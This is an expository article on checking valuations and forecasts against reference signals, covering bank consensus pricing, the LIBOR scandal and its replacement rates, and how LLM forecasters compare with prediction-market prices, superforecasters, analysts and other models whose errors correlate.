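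A control team should therefore treat the consensus as good evidence of what other banks would pay and weaker evidence of what the option is worth. The study can't show how often the whole group is wrong, because Ergun and Uthemann assumed that all the banks share a correct understanding of how prices behave and differ only in their information. That assumption rules out the possibility that the banks' pricing models share a mistake.

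Totem's quality checks could also encourage conformity. If Totem rejects a bank's submission, the bank does not receive that month's consensus price, so a bank with an unusual but correct valuation has some reason to move toward the others. Totem's staff can talk to a bank before rejecting its figure. They also check whether the bank's prices for different options are consistent with one another, which is useful because it doesn't depend on what other banks think. *Skylight finds an opening in consensus pricing* describes a newer competitor to Totem, but a second service would add little independent evidence if it collected estimates from the same banks.

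### LIBOR

Ergun and Uthemann consider manipulation less likely at Totem than in the London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR), because no financial products are tied to Totem's prices. LIBOR helped set the interest on mortgages, company loans and derivatives worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. The banks that supplied the estimates behind LIBOR also held many of those contracts.

Every working day, each bank on a panel estimated the interest rate at which it could borrow from other banks. The administrator discarded the highest and lowest quarters of the estimates and averaged the rest. This limited how far any one bank could move the result, although it was supposed to keep a bank from moving it at all.

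Suppose 16 banks submit 3.00%, 3.01%, 3.02% and so on up to 3.15%. The middle eight run from 3.04% to 3.11%, and their average is 3.075%. The bank that submitted 3.00% then changes its figure to 3.20%. The administrator discards the new figure, but 3.12% moves into the middle eight and 3.04% drops out, so LIBOR rises to 3.085%. If the bank holds derivatives that pay it three-month LIBOR on $10 billion, that hundredth of a percentage point is worth $250,000 over the three months.

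In June 2012, British and US authorities fined Barclays about £290 million. Its derivatives traders had asked the employees who made its LIBOR submissions to raise or lower them, and some traders had coordinated with other banks. Barclays had also submitted rates that were too low during the financial crisis, because the administrator published each bank's rate and a high one suggested that other banks were afraid to lend to the bank that submitted it. Several other large banks later paid penalties.

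The two motives affected the benchmark differently. Traders at different banks might want it to move in opposite directions on a given day, so some of their distortions could cancel out. In the crisis, every bank wanted to look safe, which pushed all the estimates down.

There was also little to check the submissions against. Unsecured lending between banks declined after 2008, so a bank often had to estimate a rate for a loan that nobody was making, and several answers could be reasonable on the same day. That mattered in July 2025, when the UK Supreme Court quashed the convictions of two former traders because the trial judges had not let the juries decide whether a submission influenced by trading interests could still be a genuine estimate.

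#### Rates taken from real loans

Regulators replaced LIBOR with rates calculated from actual loans. Most versions of LIBOR ended after December 2021, and the panel for dollar LIBOR made its last submissions in June 2023. The main dollar replacement is the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR). The Federal Reserve Bank of New York calculates it as the median rate, weighted by loan size, on more than a trillion dollars a day of overnight loans backed by US government debt. In Britain, the Bank of England's SONIA rate uses unsecured overnight loans.

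A bank that wants to push SOFR up has to borrow real money at above-market rates, rather than just submit a higher number, and it has to borrow enough to matter in a very large market.

The new rates measure something slightly different from LIBOR. A three-month loan between banks carries the risk that the borrower will fail, while an overnight loan backed by government debt carries almost no such risk. Many contracts that switched from three-month dollar LIBOR to SOFR therefore added a fixed 0.26 percentage points, the typical difference between the two rates over five earlier years. LIBOR was meant to rise when banks got into trouble, but this added amount stays the same.

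Rates based on transactions also require enough trading. During the market turmoil of March 2020, three of the four firms developing longer-term versions of SONIA could not publish a rate for three days because they had too little trading data. An option that trades once a month nearly always has too little data, so banks continue to check its value by asking one another.

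## AI forecasters that are shown a market price

People who forecast public events can often check their forecasts against a current market price and learn the outcome soon afterwards, whereas a bank that values a rarely traded option has no recent price to check against and may wait years for the payout. On a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a contract on Congress passing a bill by the end of June costs 40 cents, the market-implied probability is about 40%, and forecasters will know by July whether the bill passed.

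Companies now use large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, to forecast events that also have a market price. The LLM's probability is the output, the market price is the reference signal, and the outcome shows which was closer. Developers often show the LLM the price before it answers, so the price can affect the LLM's probability before anyone compares the two.

### How an LLM makes a forecast

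The simplest method is to give the LLM a question and ask for a probability. Li, Li and Cong (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* with 3,000 settled questions from Polymarket, a large prediction market. The models could not search the web or see the price. On the more recent questions, four versions of Anthropic's Claude had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192 (lower is better). A forecaster who always gave the overall percentage of yes answers would have scored about 0.216.

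More elaborate systems do better. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes one that the investment firm Bridgewater built. Ten copies of an LLM each search for news and give a probability. Another LLM looks for points on which the ten disagree, runs its own searches to settle them, and gives a corrected probability. The system uses the corrected probability if that LLM reports high confidence in it, and otherwise uses the average of the ten.

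The last step pushes the probability away from 50%, because LLMs tend to give probabilities that are too close to it. One LLM was asked whether a swimmer would still hold a world record a month later. It calculated that the record had a more than 99% chance of surviving any given week, then answered 97% to allow for unlikely events. Bridgewater's correction raises the odds to the power of 1.73, which turns 97% into 99.8%, 85% into 95% and 60% into 67%.

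A company can then take a weighted average of the finished forecast and the market price, using a known weight. If the LLM gives the bill a 70% chance and the market gives it 40%, a weight of 0.67 on the price produces about 50%.

Alternatively, the company can put the price in the LLM's prompt, along with the question and the news. How far the answer moves from the price depends on the LLM and can vary from question to question. Nobody has set a weight that could be checked. An answer close to the price also doesn't independently confirm that the price is right.

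### Bridgewater's blend

Alur and colleagues tested their system on 322 markets about politics, economics and technology that closed in April and May 2025. They asked about each market as of five dates, which made 1,610 questions. They also used 76 market questions from ForecastBench, a public test of forecasters. For each set, they used the kind of regression described earlier to fit weights on the AI's forecast and the market price, requiring the two weights to add to one.

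| Questions | AI's Brier score | Price's Brier score | Weight on the price (95% interval) | Blend's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,610 from liquid markets | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.67 (0.53 to 0.80) | 0.106 |
| 76 from ForecastBench | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.14 (0.00 to 0.58) | 0.079 |

On the larger set, the AI was less accurate than the market, but its forecasts were still useful when combined with the price. A supervisor would have improved the score from 0.126 to 0.111 by replacing the AI's forecasts with the price, and to 0.106 by blending the two. The exact weight made little difference, since the published figures imply that equal weights would have scored about 0.107. They also imply that the AI's forecasts and the price typically differed by about 21 percentage points.

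The interval for this weight may be too narrow, because five questions about the same market all depend on one outcome. If those five carried no more information than one, the interval would run from about 0.36 to 0.96. Even then, the AI should probably get some weight.

On the 76 questions, including the market price in the AI's prompt improved its score from 0.085 to 0.075. Blending the price with the resulting forecasts then made the score slightly worse, and the fitted weight on the price was low. Alur and colleagues conclude that the price added nothing to their system's forecasts, but those forecasts already reflected the price, so averaging it in again partly counted it twice.

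Small samples also make blending look worse. To score the blend fairly, Alur and colleagues left out one question at a time and fitted the weight to the other 75, which is too few for a precise estimate. The interval for the price's weight covers everything from zero to more than half.

#### What a price in the prompt can hide

On the same 76 questions, an LLM that could not search for news scored 0.116. Showing it the market price improved its score to 0.103, which closed about 42% of the gap to the version that could search. The price alone scored better than 0.103, so that score does not show that the LLM is good at forecasting. On any question without a market, the LLM would lose its main source of information.

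Alur and colleagues therefore warn that supplying market prices in a test can hide important differences in AI forecasters' ability, which is a particular problem when a company wants to use the AI where no price exists. For example, a retailer that needs to know whether a supplier will miss a delivery won't find a price for that on Polymarket.

#### Leaked answers

A test on past events can also overstate an AI's forecasting skill if its searches return the answer. When Alur and colleagues asked a search service about a company's shares as of July 2024, it returned a price from July 2025. They estimate that 1.65% of their search results leaked later information, and removing the suspicious results hardly changed their system's score on ForecastBench.

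The problem was much worse with another LLM, OpenAI's OSS-120b. It scored 0.108 on the 1,610 questions, which would have beaten the market's 0.111. But 17% of its searches returned leaked information about the outcome, affecting 57% of the questions. A company that fitted a blending weight to those forecasts would have trusted the LLM far too much.

Testing a forecaster on events that haven't happened yet prevents the answers from leaking into its forecasts. In August 2025, Bridgewater's system forecast live markets without seeing their prices. On the 64 markets that closed by 26 August, it scored 0.100 and the market scored 0.111 (lower is better), but 64 markets are too few to show that the AI was better.

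Another 1,750 forecasts concerned markets that were still open, so Alur and colleagues scored them by their distance from the market price, reasoning that a skilled forecaster would seldom be far from it. This is a fair way to check whether searching for news helps, but it rewards copying the price, so it can't show whether an AI improves on the market.

### The score for submitting the price unchanged

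ForecastBench provides a better test of that. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which runs it, releases rounds of 500 questions to AI developers. Half come from statistical databases, and the other half are "market questions" from Polymarket and three other forecasting platforms. For market questions, the sets include the price from ten days before the forecasts are due. Some of these "prices" are combined user forecasts, because platforms such as Metaculus don't have their users trade.

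ForecastBench reports accuracy on an index from 0 to 100, calculated as 100 × (1 − √Brier score). A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always answers 50% scores 50. ForecastBench adjusts market-question scores for difficulty before converting them to this scale, by comparing each forecast's error with the market's error on that question.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates the score a forecaster would get by submitting the price it was shown. On 11 August 2026, market prices from the day forecasts were due had an average Brier score of 0.0769, or 72.26 on the index. The price in the prompt is ten days older and its Brier score is about 0.0076 worse, so a forecaster that copied it would score 70.93 on the index.

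| Forecaster on market questions | Index |
|---|---|
| FRI's baseline models, not shown the price | 51.5 |
| FRI's baseline models, shown the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who submits the shown price unchanged | 70.93 |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

The baseline models' changes to the market price made it less accurate. Seeing the price raised their score by more than 16 points, but they would have scored almost three points higher, at 70.93, by repeating it unchanged. Without that comparison, the 16-point gain would make the models seem to use the price very well.

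#### How many entries beat the market

Dominus also tested 527 entries with at least 50 settled market questions each. Of these, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, about 13 entries would seem to beat the market by luck at the usual level of significance, even if all 527 were exactly as good as the market.

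This test compared the entries with the price on the due date, which was more accurate than the price in the question set and so harder to beat. Some of the 442 may therefore have improved on the price they were given. On the published leaderboard, 204 of 273 entries scored no higher than copying did, at 70.93. The other 69 scored higher, though some were probably lucky and others may have used a newer price.

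A forecaster that scores below 70.93 can still have something to add, as Bridgewater's blend showed. People can use the copying score to decide whether to rely on a forecast as submitted, and the regression to decide whether to give it some weight in a blend.

Most LLMs may add little information to a market price. *Beyond Brier* (2026), from the forecasting company Vaticinus Research, estimated how much information leading models added beyond the market price in 25 ForecastBench rounds. The amount stayed close to zero from 2024 to 2026, and larger models did no better, while superforecasters added far more in the one round they took part in. This result doesn't necessarily contradict Bridgewater's, because the two used different questions and Bridgewater's system does much more than query an LLM once.

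#### Entries that resemble the price

Some LLMs do little more than copy the market price they are shown. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* quotes FRI's finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. On 26 of 122 questions, it submitted exactly the market price.

In one anonymous entry near the top of the leaderboard, 67% of forecasts were within half a percentage point of a market price. This is suspicious but doesn't prove copying, because about half of the market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, and any competent forecaster will be close to the market when the answer is nearly certain.

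### The dispute over parity with superforecasters

Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them in accuracy. The best system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which no AI had done before.

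The test of whether Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave a p-value of 0.41, so the difference between them could easily be chance. This doesn't show that they are equally accurate, because a test with little data often misses a real difference. FRI noted that the results fit parity better than an AI lead, and that its superforecasters had last made forecasts in 2024.

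A week later, Good Judgment, which employs superforecasters and sells their forecasts, objected in *Not So Fast* that FRI was comparing AI systems that keep improving with human forecasts from July 2024. The superforecasters had also worked largely alone and with little chance to update, although research has found that they do better in teams. And FRI did not address in its announcement whether the best systems were copying prices.

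The company has an obvious interest in the answer, but the first objection is sound. The AI systems and the superforecasters answered different questions, so FRI's comparison depends on its adjustment for question difficulty.

Comparing the superforecasters with the market doesn't require that adjustment. On the 57 settled market questions from their round, they had a Brier score of 0.083, and the market had 0.100. The superforecasters had also seen the market price. One wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right", but on average their changes to the price improved it.

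Dominus found that only Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close to beating the market, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 before correction for multiple tests. Dominus argues that the uncorrected figures are fair because other people had singled out both entries before the analysis. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, whom FRI recruited as a standard of comparison, but less convincing for Cassi, which FRI singled out because it topped the leaderboard on largely the same data that Dominus analyzed.

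#### Why the superforecasters' score fell

In April 2026, Good Judgment noted that superforecasters led the best AI on ForecastBench's market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August the superforecasters' score had fallen to 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts. ForecastBench adds each forecaster's average difference from the market to the market's average error on all settled questions. That average error had risen by 37%, which lowered the score for the same forecasts.

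The score for copying the price changes in the same way. In April, a forecaster able to submit the due-date price would have scored 76.31, so the best AI, at 75.8, did slightly worse than the market. Comparing that 75.8 with August's copying score of 70.93 would wrongly suggest that the AI was well ahead of the market.

#### Interest-rate decisions and Senate races

Good Judgment also described a Financial Times test that compared an AI, the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. The AI was about as accurate as the market. This is unsurprising, since according to its explanation for April 2026, it relied heavily on market-based trackers. An AI that can search the web may find a price even if nobody puts one in its prompt. Bridgewater blocked the websites of the largest prediction markets for this reason.

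The company says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on rate decisions. It cites September 2025, when they gave a rate cut a 100% chance and the market gave it a chance in the low 90s. One such success adds little to a forecaster's record, because moving from 92% to 100% improves the Brier score by 0.006 if the cut happens and worsens it by 0.154 if it doesn't.

After the November 2026 elections, Good Judgment published another comparison, *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026). It gives Brier scores of 0.086 for superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket across 16 races, assuming that the Democrat won the undecided race in Alaska. The superforecasters would still be ahead if the Republican won.

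Sixteen races on one night provide less evidence than 16 unrelated questions. In Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, superforecasters gave the Democratic candidates a better chance than Polymarket did, and all three won. If Democrats did better than expected nationally, one correct judgement about the national mood could explain why the superforecasters were more accurate in all three races.

#### Newer comparisons

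FRI planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026 but had apparently published no results by early December. Alexander (2026) had talked to people at FRI before writing *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, dated 19 November, but still cited the July announcement.

Metaculus has more recent human forecasts. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question on Metaculus's scale, a difference that was far from significant. A year earlier, in the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. This supports FRI's view that the best AI systems have roughly caught up, but it doesn't show whether either group can improve on a market price.

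### When it pays to depart from the price

If a company could tell in advance which kinds of questions an AI forecasts better than the market, it could give the AI more weight on those questions and use the market price for the rest.

*TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested ten LLMs on 150 markets from Kalshi, a regulated US exchange. Each LLM made forecasts at five points in each market's life, from just after it opened to just before it closed. The LLMs could search for news published before each forecast but were not shown the market price.

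The best of these forecasters, Claude Opus 4.5, had a Brier score (lower is better) 17% lower than the market's just after the market opened and 83% higher just before it closed. Lee and colleagues think early prices may reflect only a few traders' knowledge, which leaves public information for an AI to find. Later prices include many more people's knowledge.

The market's uncertainty also mattered. The last two columns of the table cover cases where Claude's forecast and the market price differed by more than 20 points.

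| Market price | Claude's Brier score compared with the market's | Large disagreements | Claude was closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40–60% | 30% lower | 68 | 81% |
| 30–40% or 60–70% | 7% lower | 52 | 65% |
| Below 10% or above 90% | 69% higher | 81 | 20% |

When the price was between these ranges, Claude's score was 19% higher than the market's.

Part of the explanation is that a 20-point gap takes much stronger evidence to justify when the price is near 0% or 100%. Moving from 45% to 65% requires evidence that multiplies the odds by 2.3, while moving from 5% to 25% requires evidence that multiplies them by 6.3. A policy that accepts any AI forecast within 20 points of the price would therefore allow larger changes in the odds near 0% or 100% than near 50%, which is the opposite of what these results support. Limiting the change in odds instead would avoid this.

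The figures are rough. Lee and colleagues give no margins of error, and a single market can appear in the table up to five times. Half of the markets had attracted less than about $35,000 in trades, so the AI might do worse against a busier market. Claude beat the market on sports and economic data, but all ten LLMs did worse than it on politics and finance.

Lee and colleagues suggest choosing, for each question, whether to use the AI or defer to the market, but they did not test this policy on new markets. They also averaged the forecasts of pairs of LLMs, and the best pair was still slightly worse than the market overall.

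#### Predicting what executives will say

In *Forecasting Future Language*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested how an LLM forecasts when it is shown the market price. They used 856 "mention markets" on Kalshi, in which traders bet on whether a company's executives will say a particular word during their next call with investors. One of the researchers worked at Kalshi. A week before each call, the LLM received recent news and the transcript of the company's previous call.

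| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| LLM without the price | 0.199 |
| LLM with the price listed among the other information | 0.167 |
| LLM instructed to start from the price and revise it | 0.147 |
| Price alone | 0.140 |
| Average with 70% weight on the price and 30% on the revised forecast | 0.139 |

When the price was just another item in the prompt, the LLM's forecasts often strayed too far from it. Telling the LLM to treat the price as a starting point removed about three-quarters of its disadvantage against the market, but it still would have done better by submitting the price unchanged.

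Only the blend beat the price, and by just 0.001. Kim and colleagues chose the weight on separate data, so they did not pick it for giving the best result. But by a rough calculation, the standard error of the difference is also about 0.001, so the improvement could easily be luck. Bridgewater's blend improved on the price by almost five times as much.

The LLM's disagreements with the market partly fit the pattern in TimeSeek. In 70 cases, the revised forecast and the price were on opposite sides of 50%. The LLM was closer to the outcome in 22 of the 38 cases where the price was between 50% and 70%, but in only one of the 14 where it was above 70%. However, 22 out of 38 is not clearly better than chance, and the LLM was closer in only five of the 18 cases where the price was below 50%.

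Both studies therefore give good reason to stay near the price when the market is confident. The evidence for departing from it when the market is unsure is weaker, because it comes mainly from 68 disagreements involving one LLM.

### How reliable prediction-market prices are

Prices on the large platforms are accurate on average. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled questions on four platforms. Events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but the forecasts were systematically biased in some high-stakes areas.

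In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Le (2026) examined 292 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket and found that the reliability of a price depends on the subject, the time left before the answer is known and the size of the trades. Giving the price the same weight on every question is therefore a compromise. A company with enough past forecasts could fit separate weights for politics and economics, or for different amounts of time remaining.

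A platform's good Brier score doesn't show that its price should get more weight on a hard question. *Empirical calibration of Polymarket* reports a Brier score of 0.025 for Polymarket one day before settlement, when many of the answers are nearly certain. The market scored 0.111 on Bridgewater's 1,610 questions, some of which were forecast three months or more ahead.

#### Shocks, leaks and manipulation

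Prices can swing sharply after alarming news. Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* (2026) reports that when an outbreak of hantavirus on a cruise ship became public in May 2026, Polymarket traders put the chance of a declared pandemic that year at 19%. The price later fell to 5%. If an AI had forecast 3% throughout, a blended forecast with a weight of 0.67 on the price would have been about 14% at the peak and 4% afterwards. Traders may have overreacted at first, or later news may have been reassuring. Averaging the price over several days would make a forecast less sensitive to such swings, but also slower to react to real news.

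A sudden price move can also mean somebody knows the answer. In October 2025, bets on the Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado surged hours before she won the Nobel Peace Prize, and Norwegian officials investigated. If the bets came from a leak, they made the price more accurate. An AI that searched only public news could not have found the leaked information, and a supervisor who dismissed the jump as noise would have made the forecast worse.

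There is much less evidence about deliberate manipulation. *Superforecasters learning to choose easier questions*, an online discussion, quotes a 2003 history of election betting by Rhode and Strumpf, according to which newspapers in the first half of the 20th century sometimes carried accusations that political partisans were manipulating the reported odds to make their candidate look like the winner. These accusations don't establish that partisans manipulated the odds or that any manipulation worked.

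Manipulation is cheaper in a small market. Bridgewater's test excluded markets with fewer than 5,000 contracts traded, but at 40 cents each, 5,000 contracts cost only $2,000. If someone buys enough contracts to push a price from 40% to 60%, a blend with a weight of 0.67 on that price rises by 13 points even if the AI's own forecast stays the same. If the AI also has the price in its prompt, its forecast will probably rise too, moving the blend further. A company could reduce this risk by requiring more trading before it uses a price, and by holding the forecast when the same event has very different prices on Kalshi and Polymarket.

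## AI outputs checked against analysts, crowds and other models

Many quantities that companies ask AI to forecast have no market price. A supervisor can still compare the AI's forecast with peer benchmarks, which are forecasts from other sources such as professional analysts, a crowd of volunteers or a second AI model. These forecasters can usually repeat the common view without staking money on it, so their agreement may be weak evidence.

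### Earnings forecasts tied to the analysts' average

Analysts forecast a company's profit per share for the coming quarter, and the company later reports the actual figure. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, tested how well 13 LLMs could make the same forecasts from the quarterly reports that US companies file with the SEC. The study covers 45,964 filings from 2001 to 2024.

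Each LLM received the section of a company's report in which managers discuss its results, the company's financial rankings among firms that filed on the same day, and a summary of analysts' forecasts from before the filing. It then forecast the next quarter's earnings in two ways. In the direct version, it gave a figure, such as $1.15 per share. In the anchored version, it gave an adjustment to the analysts' average, such as +$0.03, which a program added to that average. The anchored prompt allowed adjustments of up to $3 either way but instructed the LLM to stay near zero unless the filing gave strong evidence for a change.

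Anchoring raised the proportion of forecasts that fell between the analysts' lowest and highest figures from 41.1% to 59.5%. But the average error against reported earnings rose by 10.8 dollars per share.

A forecast can easily get closer to the analysts' forecasts while getting further from the actual result. Suppose five analysts forecast $0.95, $1.00, $1.02, $1.03 and $1.10, and the company reports $1.20. A direct forecast of $1.15 is outside the analysts' range but misses by only 5 cents. Adding $0.03 to the analysts' average of $1.02 gives $1.05, which is inside the range but misses by 15 cents.

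#### Why the average error rose

An increase of $10.80 can't be typical, because most companies earn much less than that per share in a quarter. If the LLMs kept to the $3 limit, an anchored forecast could miss by at most $3 more than the analysts' average forecast did. That forecast would then have to miss by at least $7.80 on average across the sample, which is implausible unless a few records are extreme.

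Such records could come from changes in the number of shares. A company that combines every 100 shares into one multiplies its earnings per share by 100, and a database might then compare a forecast from before the change with a result from after it. An LLM making a direct forecast could ignore an analysts' average that made no sense beside the filing, while an anchored forecast would include the error. The program may also have accepted answers from some LLMs that exceeded the limit.

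Wang and colleagues found a milder result when they counted how often an LLM's error was smaller than the median analyst's, regardless of by how much. Anchoring raised this share by 1.2 percentage points, which was not significant. The share of forecasts that beat the best analyst fell by 7.4 points, but a forecast close to a group's average will seldom be the most accurate in the group. The safest conclusion is that anchoring made the forecasts closer to the analysts' but not typically more accurate.

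All 13 LLMs were small, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and far less capable than the leading models of 2026. Size alone can't explain the difference between the two versions, since the same LLMs produced both. But small LLMs may be especially bad at choosing adjustments, and a stronger model might do better. With direct forecasts, each LLM's average position among the analysts was between the 37th and 49th percentiles. With anchoring, the averages ranged from about the 30th to the 75th, so some LLMs habitually adjusted too low or too high.

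The direct prompt, like the anchored one, showed the LLM the analysts' average and told it to use that average as an anchor, so the experiment compares two ways of answering rather than forecasts made with and without the reference. The anchored prompt also contained stronger warnings against large changes. Wang and colleagues did not score the analysts' average left unchanged, which would have shown whether the LLMs' adjustments improved on it.

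In a separate task, the LLMs ranked companies by how their shares would perform after the filing. Adding the financial rankings to the managers' discussion improved the correlation with actual returns by 0.0089, while adding the analysts' expectations lowered it by 0.0003. Investors already knew what the analysts expected, so share prices had probably adjusted before the filing.

### A prompt tuned to match the crowd

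Metaculus combines its users' forecasts into a "community prediction". In *Analysis of Automated Prompt Engineering for Forecasting* (June 2025), Wilson used this prediction to search for better prompts for Metaculus's forecasting bots.

A program began with the prompt that Metaculus's bots already used. Other AI systems wrote 25 new prompts, and the program tested them on 112 questions. An LLM then modified and combined the five best to produce another batch, and the process continued until the program had tested 100 prompts.

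The questions were still open, so Wilson scored each forecast as if the crowd's probability were the true one. This avoids waiting for outcomes and removes the luck in any single result. Always answering 50% scores zero, and matching the crowd exactly earns the highest possible score, which was 38.8 on a separate set of 230 test questions. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 21.5 on that set with the best tuned prompt and 15.0 with the original, although the margins of error overlapped. A smaller OpenAI model improved more, while DeepSeek-R1 did not improve.

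Wilson warned that this method penalizes a bot for being more accurate than the crowd. Suppose the crowd gives an event a 60% chance when the true chance is 90%. Scored against the crowd, a bot that answers 90% gets −42 and one that answers 60% gets 3. Scored against outcomes, they would average 53 and 20, respectively.

In live forecasting in fall 2025, GPT-4.1 with the tuned prompt averaged 2.76 points per question and with its ordinary prompt 4.71, over about 350 questions. Metaculus published a second write-up of its prompt experiments in May 2026. It offered several explanations for the reversal but had tested none of them:

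- Some community predictions may have been out of date, so the tuning rewarded forecasts that ignored recent news.
- The prompt may have become better at guessing what people believe than at predicting what will happen.
- The tuning scored one forecast per question, while Metaculus's live bots normally combine five. A prompt that makes a single forecast steadier may be less useful when averaging already does this.
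- The tuning questions may not have resembled the live ones. They all had yes-or-no answers, while the tournaments also ask for numbers and choices among several options.

The reversal may also be due to chance. The gap of 1.95 points is smaller than the margins of error on bots' average scores in a similar tournament in spring 2026, which were about three to four points. A question-by-question comparison would be more precise.

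The spring tournament also gave a more favorable result. A GPT-4.1 bot with an "optimized prompt" came seventh among the 65 bots that Metaculus ran itself, with 6.84 points per question, and no GPT-4.1 bot with the ordinary prompt was in the top 12. The results don't identify which optimized prompt it used. The experiments therefore show that a better score against the crowd is poor evidence of better forecasts, but not that tuning to a crowd always makes forecasts worse.

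### The Silicon Crowd

An earlier experiment gave LLMs the crowd's forecast directly. It appears in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, a 2024 paper by Philipp Schoenegger, Philip Tetlock and two colleagues, which contains two studies. The first, as described in Douven's *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), took the median forecast of 12 LLMs on 31 questions from a live tournament. Its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of a crowd of 925 people, but with only 31 questions, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

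In the second study, the researchers showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the median human forecast and asked them to revise their own. Knowledge at Wharton reports that human input improved the models' accuracy by 17% to 28%, but that averaging the human and AI forecasts worked better.

The improvement alone is weak evidence that the LLMs used the reference well, because moving toward a more accurate forecaster usually helps. Averaging is the fairer comparison because it uses the same two numbers the LLMs had. The LLMs could also consider the reasons behind their own forecasts, yet they did worse than the average. In the study of company calls, the LLM that revised market prices also did worse than a fixed blend.

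#### Pooling more models

Metaculus tested whether more LLMs could replace the humans in an averaged forecast by comparing teams of bots with a team of ten professional forecasters in its spring 2026 tournament. The best bot alone scored 4.5 points per question below the professionals, and teams of two to ten bots scored about 2 points below them. The teams got worse as Metaculus added weaker bots, up to a team of all 173.

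Douven asked 15 LLMs, without web search, about 254 questions from Manifold, a play-money prediction market. On the 94 questions that closed after the LLMs' training data ended, their average forecast had a Brier score of 0.313. That is worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%, so adding more LLMs of the same kind would not have produced a good reference signal.

A regression that gave each LLM its own weight did better, scoring 0.241. The weights had a correlation of 0.48 with the independence of each LLM's errors and almost none with its accuracy. This fits the arithmetic of combining forecasts, in which error correlation matters as well as accuracy. But with 15 LLMs, a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

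Much of the gain may have come just from moving overconfident forecasts back toward 50%. Douven also found a formula that used only two of the LLMs, kept every probability between 27% and 73%, and scored 0.243 on the same questions.

### How often models make the same mistakes

LLMs learn from much of the same text, so a second LLM may repeat the first one's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens on multiple-choice tests. On one public leaderboard, with 71 LLMs and 14,042 questions, two LLMs that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong options would have matched 33% of the time. On another leaderboard, where most questions had more options, the LLMs matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

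LLMs were more likely to make the same mistakes if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. Accurate LLMs also tended to share mistakes when they had neither in common. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two. A supervisor who checks a model against one from another company may therefore be consulting almost the same model twice.

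The questions may cause part of the overlap. A tempting wrong option can mislead LLMs that reason separately. If the answer key is wrong, accurate LLMs will agree on an answer that the test marks as a mistake. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) lists flawed questions as a possible cause, along with shared misconceptions and biases from training. It compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 difficult questions, and all four models tested got six of them wrong. The sample is small, but the models tended to be confident in their shared wrong answers, so asking them how sure they are would not reliably expose the errors.

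Replacing a model's answers with a majority vote doesn't necessarily improve them either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), LLMs that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 LLMs was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best LLM alone was right on 90.5%.

The same study found that at least one of the 15 LLMs was right on 98.4% of the questions. Its description of the group as collectively knowing the answers is too generous. If each question had four options, at least one of 15 people guessing at random would be right on about 98.7% of them.

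Shared judgements can also affect people who seek a second opinion. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms each used a randomly chosen LLM to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants independently at random. Some applicants may have been poor candidates whom every firm was right to reject, but the firms' assessments were not independent.

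### What a second model's agreement adds

Suppose a company uses an LLM to check factual claims before it publishes them. The main danger is a false claim that both this LLM and a second one accept. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the share of false claims that two models both accept as

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that the two models accept, and r is the correlation between their errors. If one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%, then 0.5% of false claims get past both when their errors are independent. If every false claim the better model accepts also gets past the other, 5% get past both, ten times as many.

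In this example, two models each judge 1,000 true claims and 1,000 false ones. Each model accepts 90% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, so a claim that one model accepts has a 90% chance of being true. The table shows how much the second model's agreement raises that chance, assuming the models' errors are equally correlated on true and false claims.

| Error correlation | True claims both accept | False claims both accept | Chance that a claim both accept is true |
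|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 810 | 10 | 98.8% |
| 0.26 | 833 | 33 | 96.1% |
| 0.36 | 842 | 42 | 95.2% |
| 0.80 | 882 | 82 | 91.5% |
| 1 | 900 | 100 | 90.0% |

At a correlation of 0.80, agreement raises the chance that a claim is true by only 1.5 percentage points. A supervisor who assumed independence would expect about one in 80 accepted claims to be false, when about one in 12 would be.

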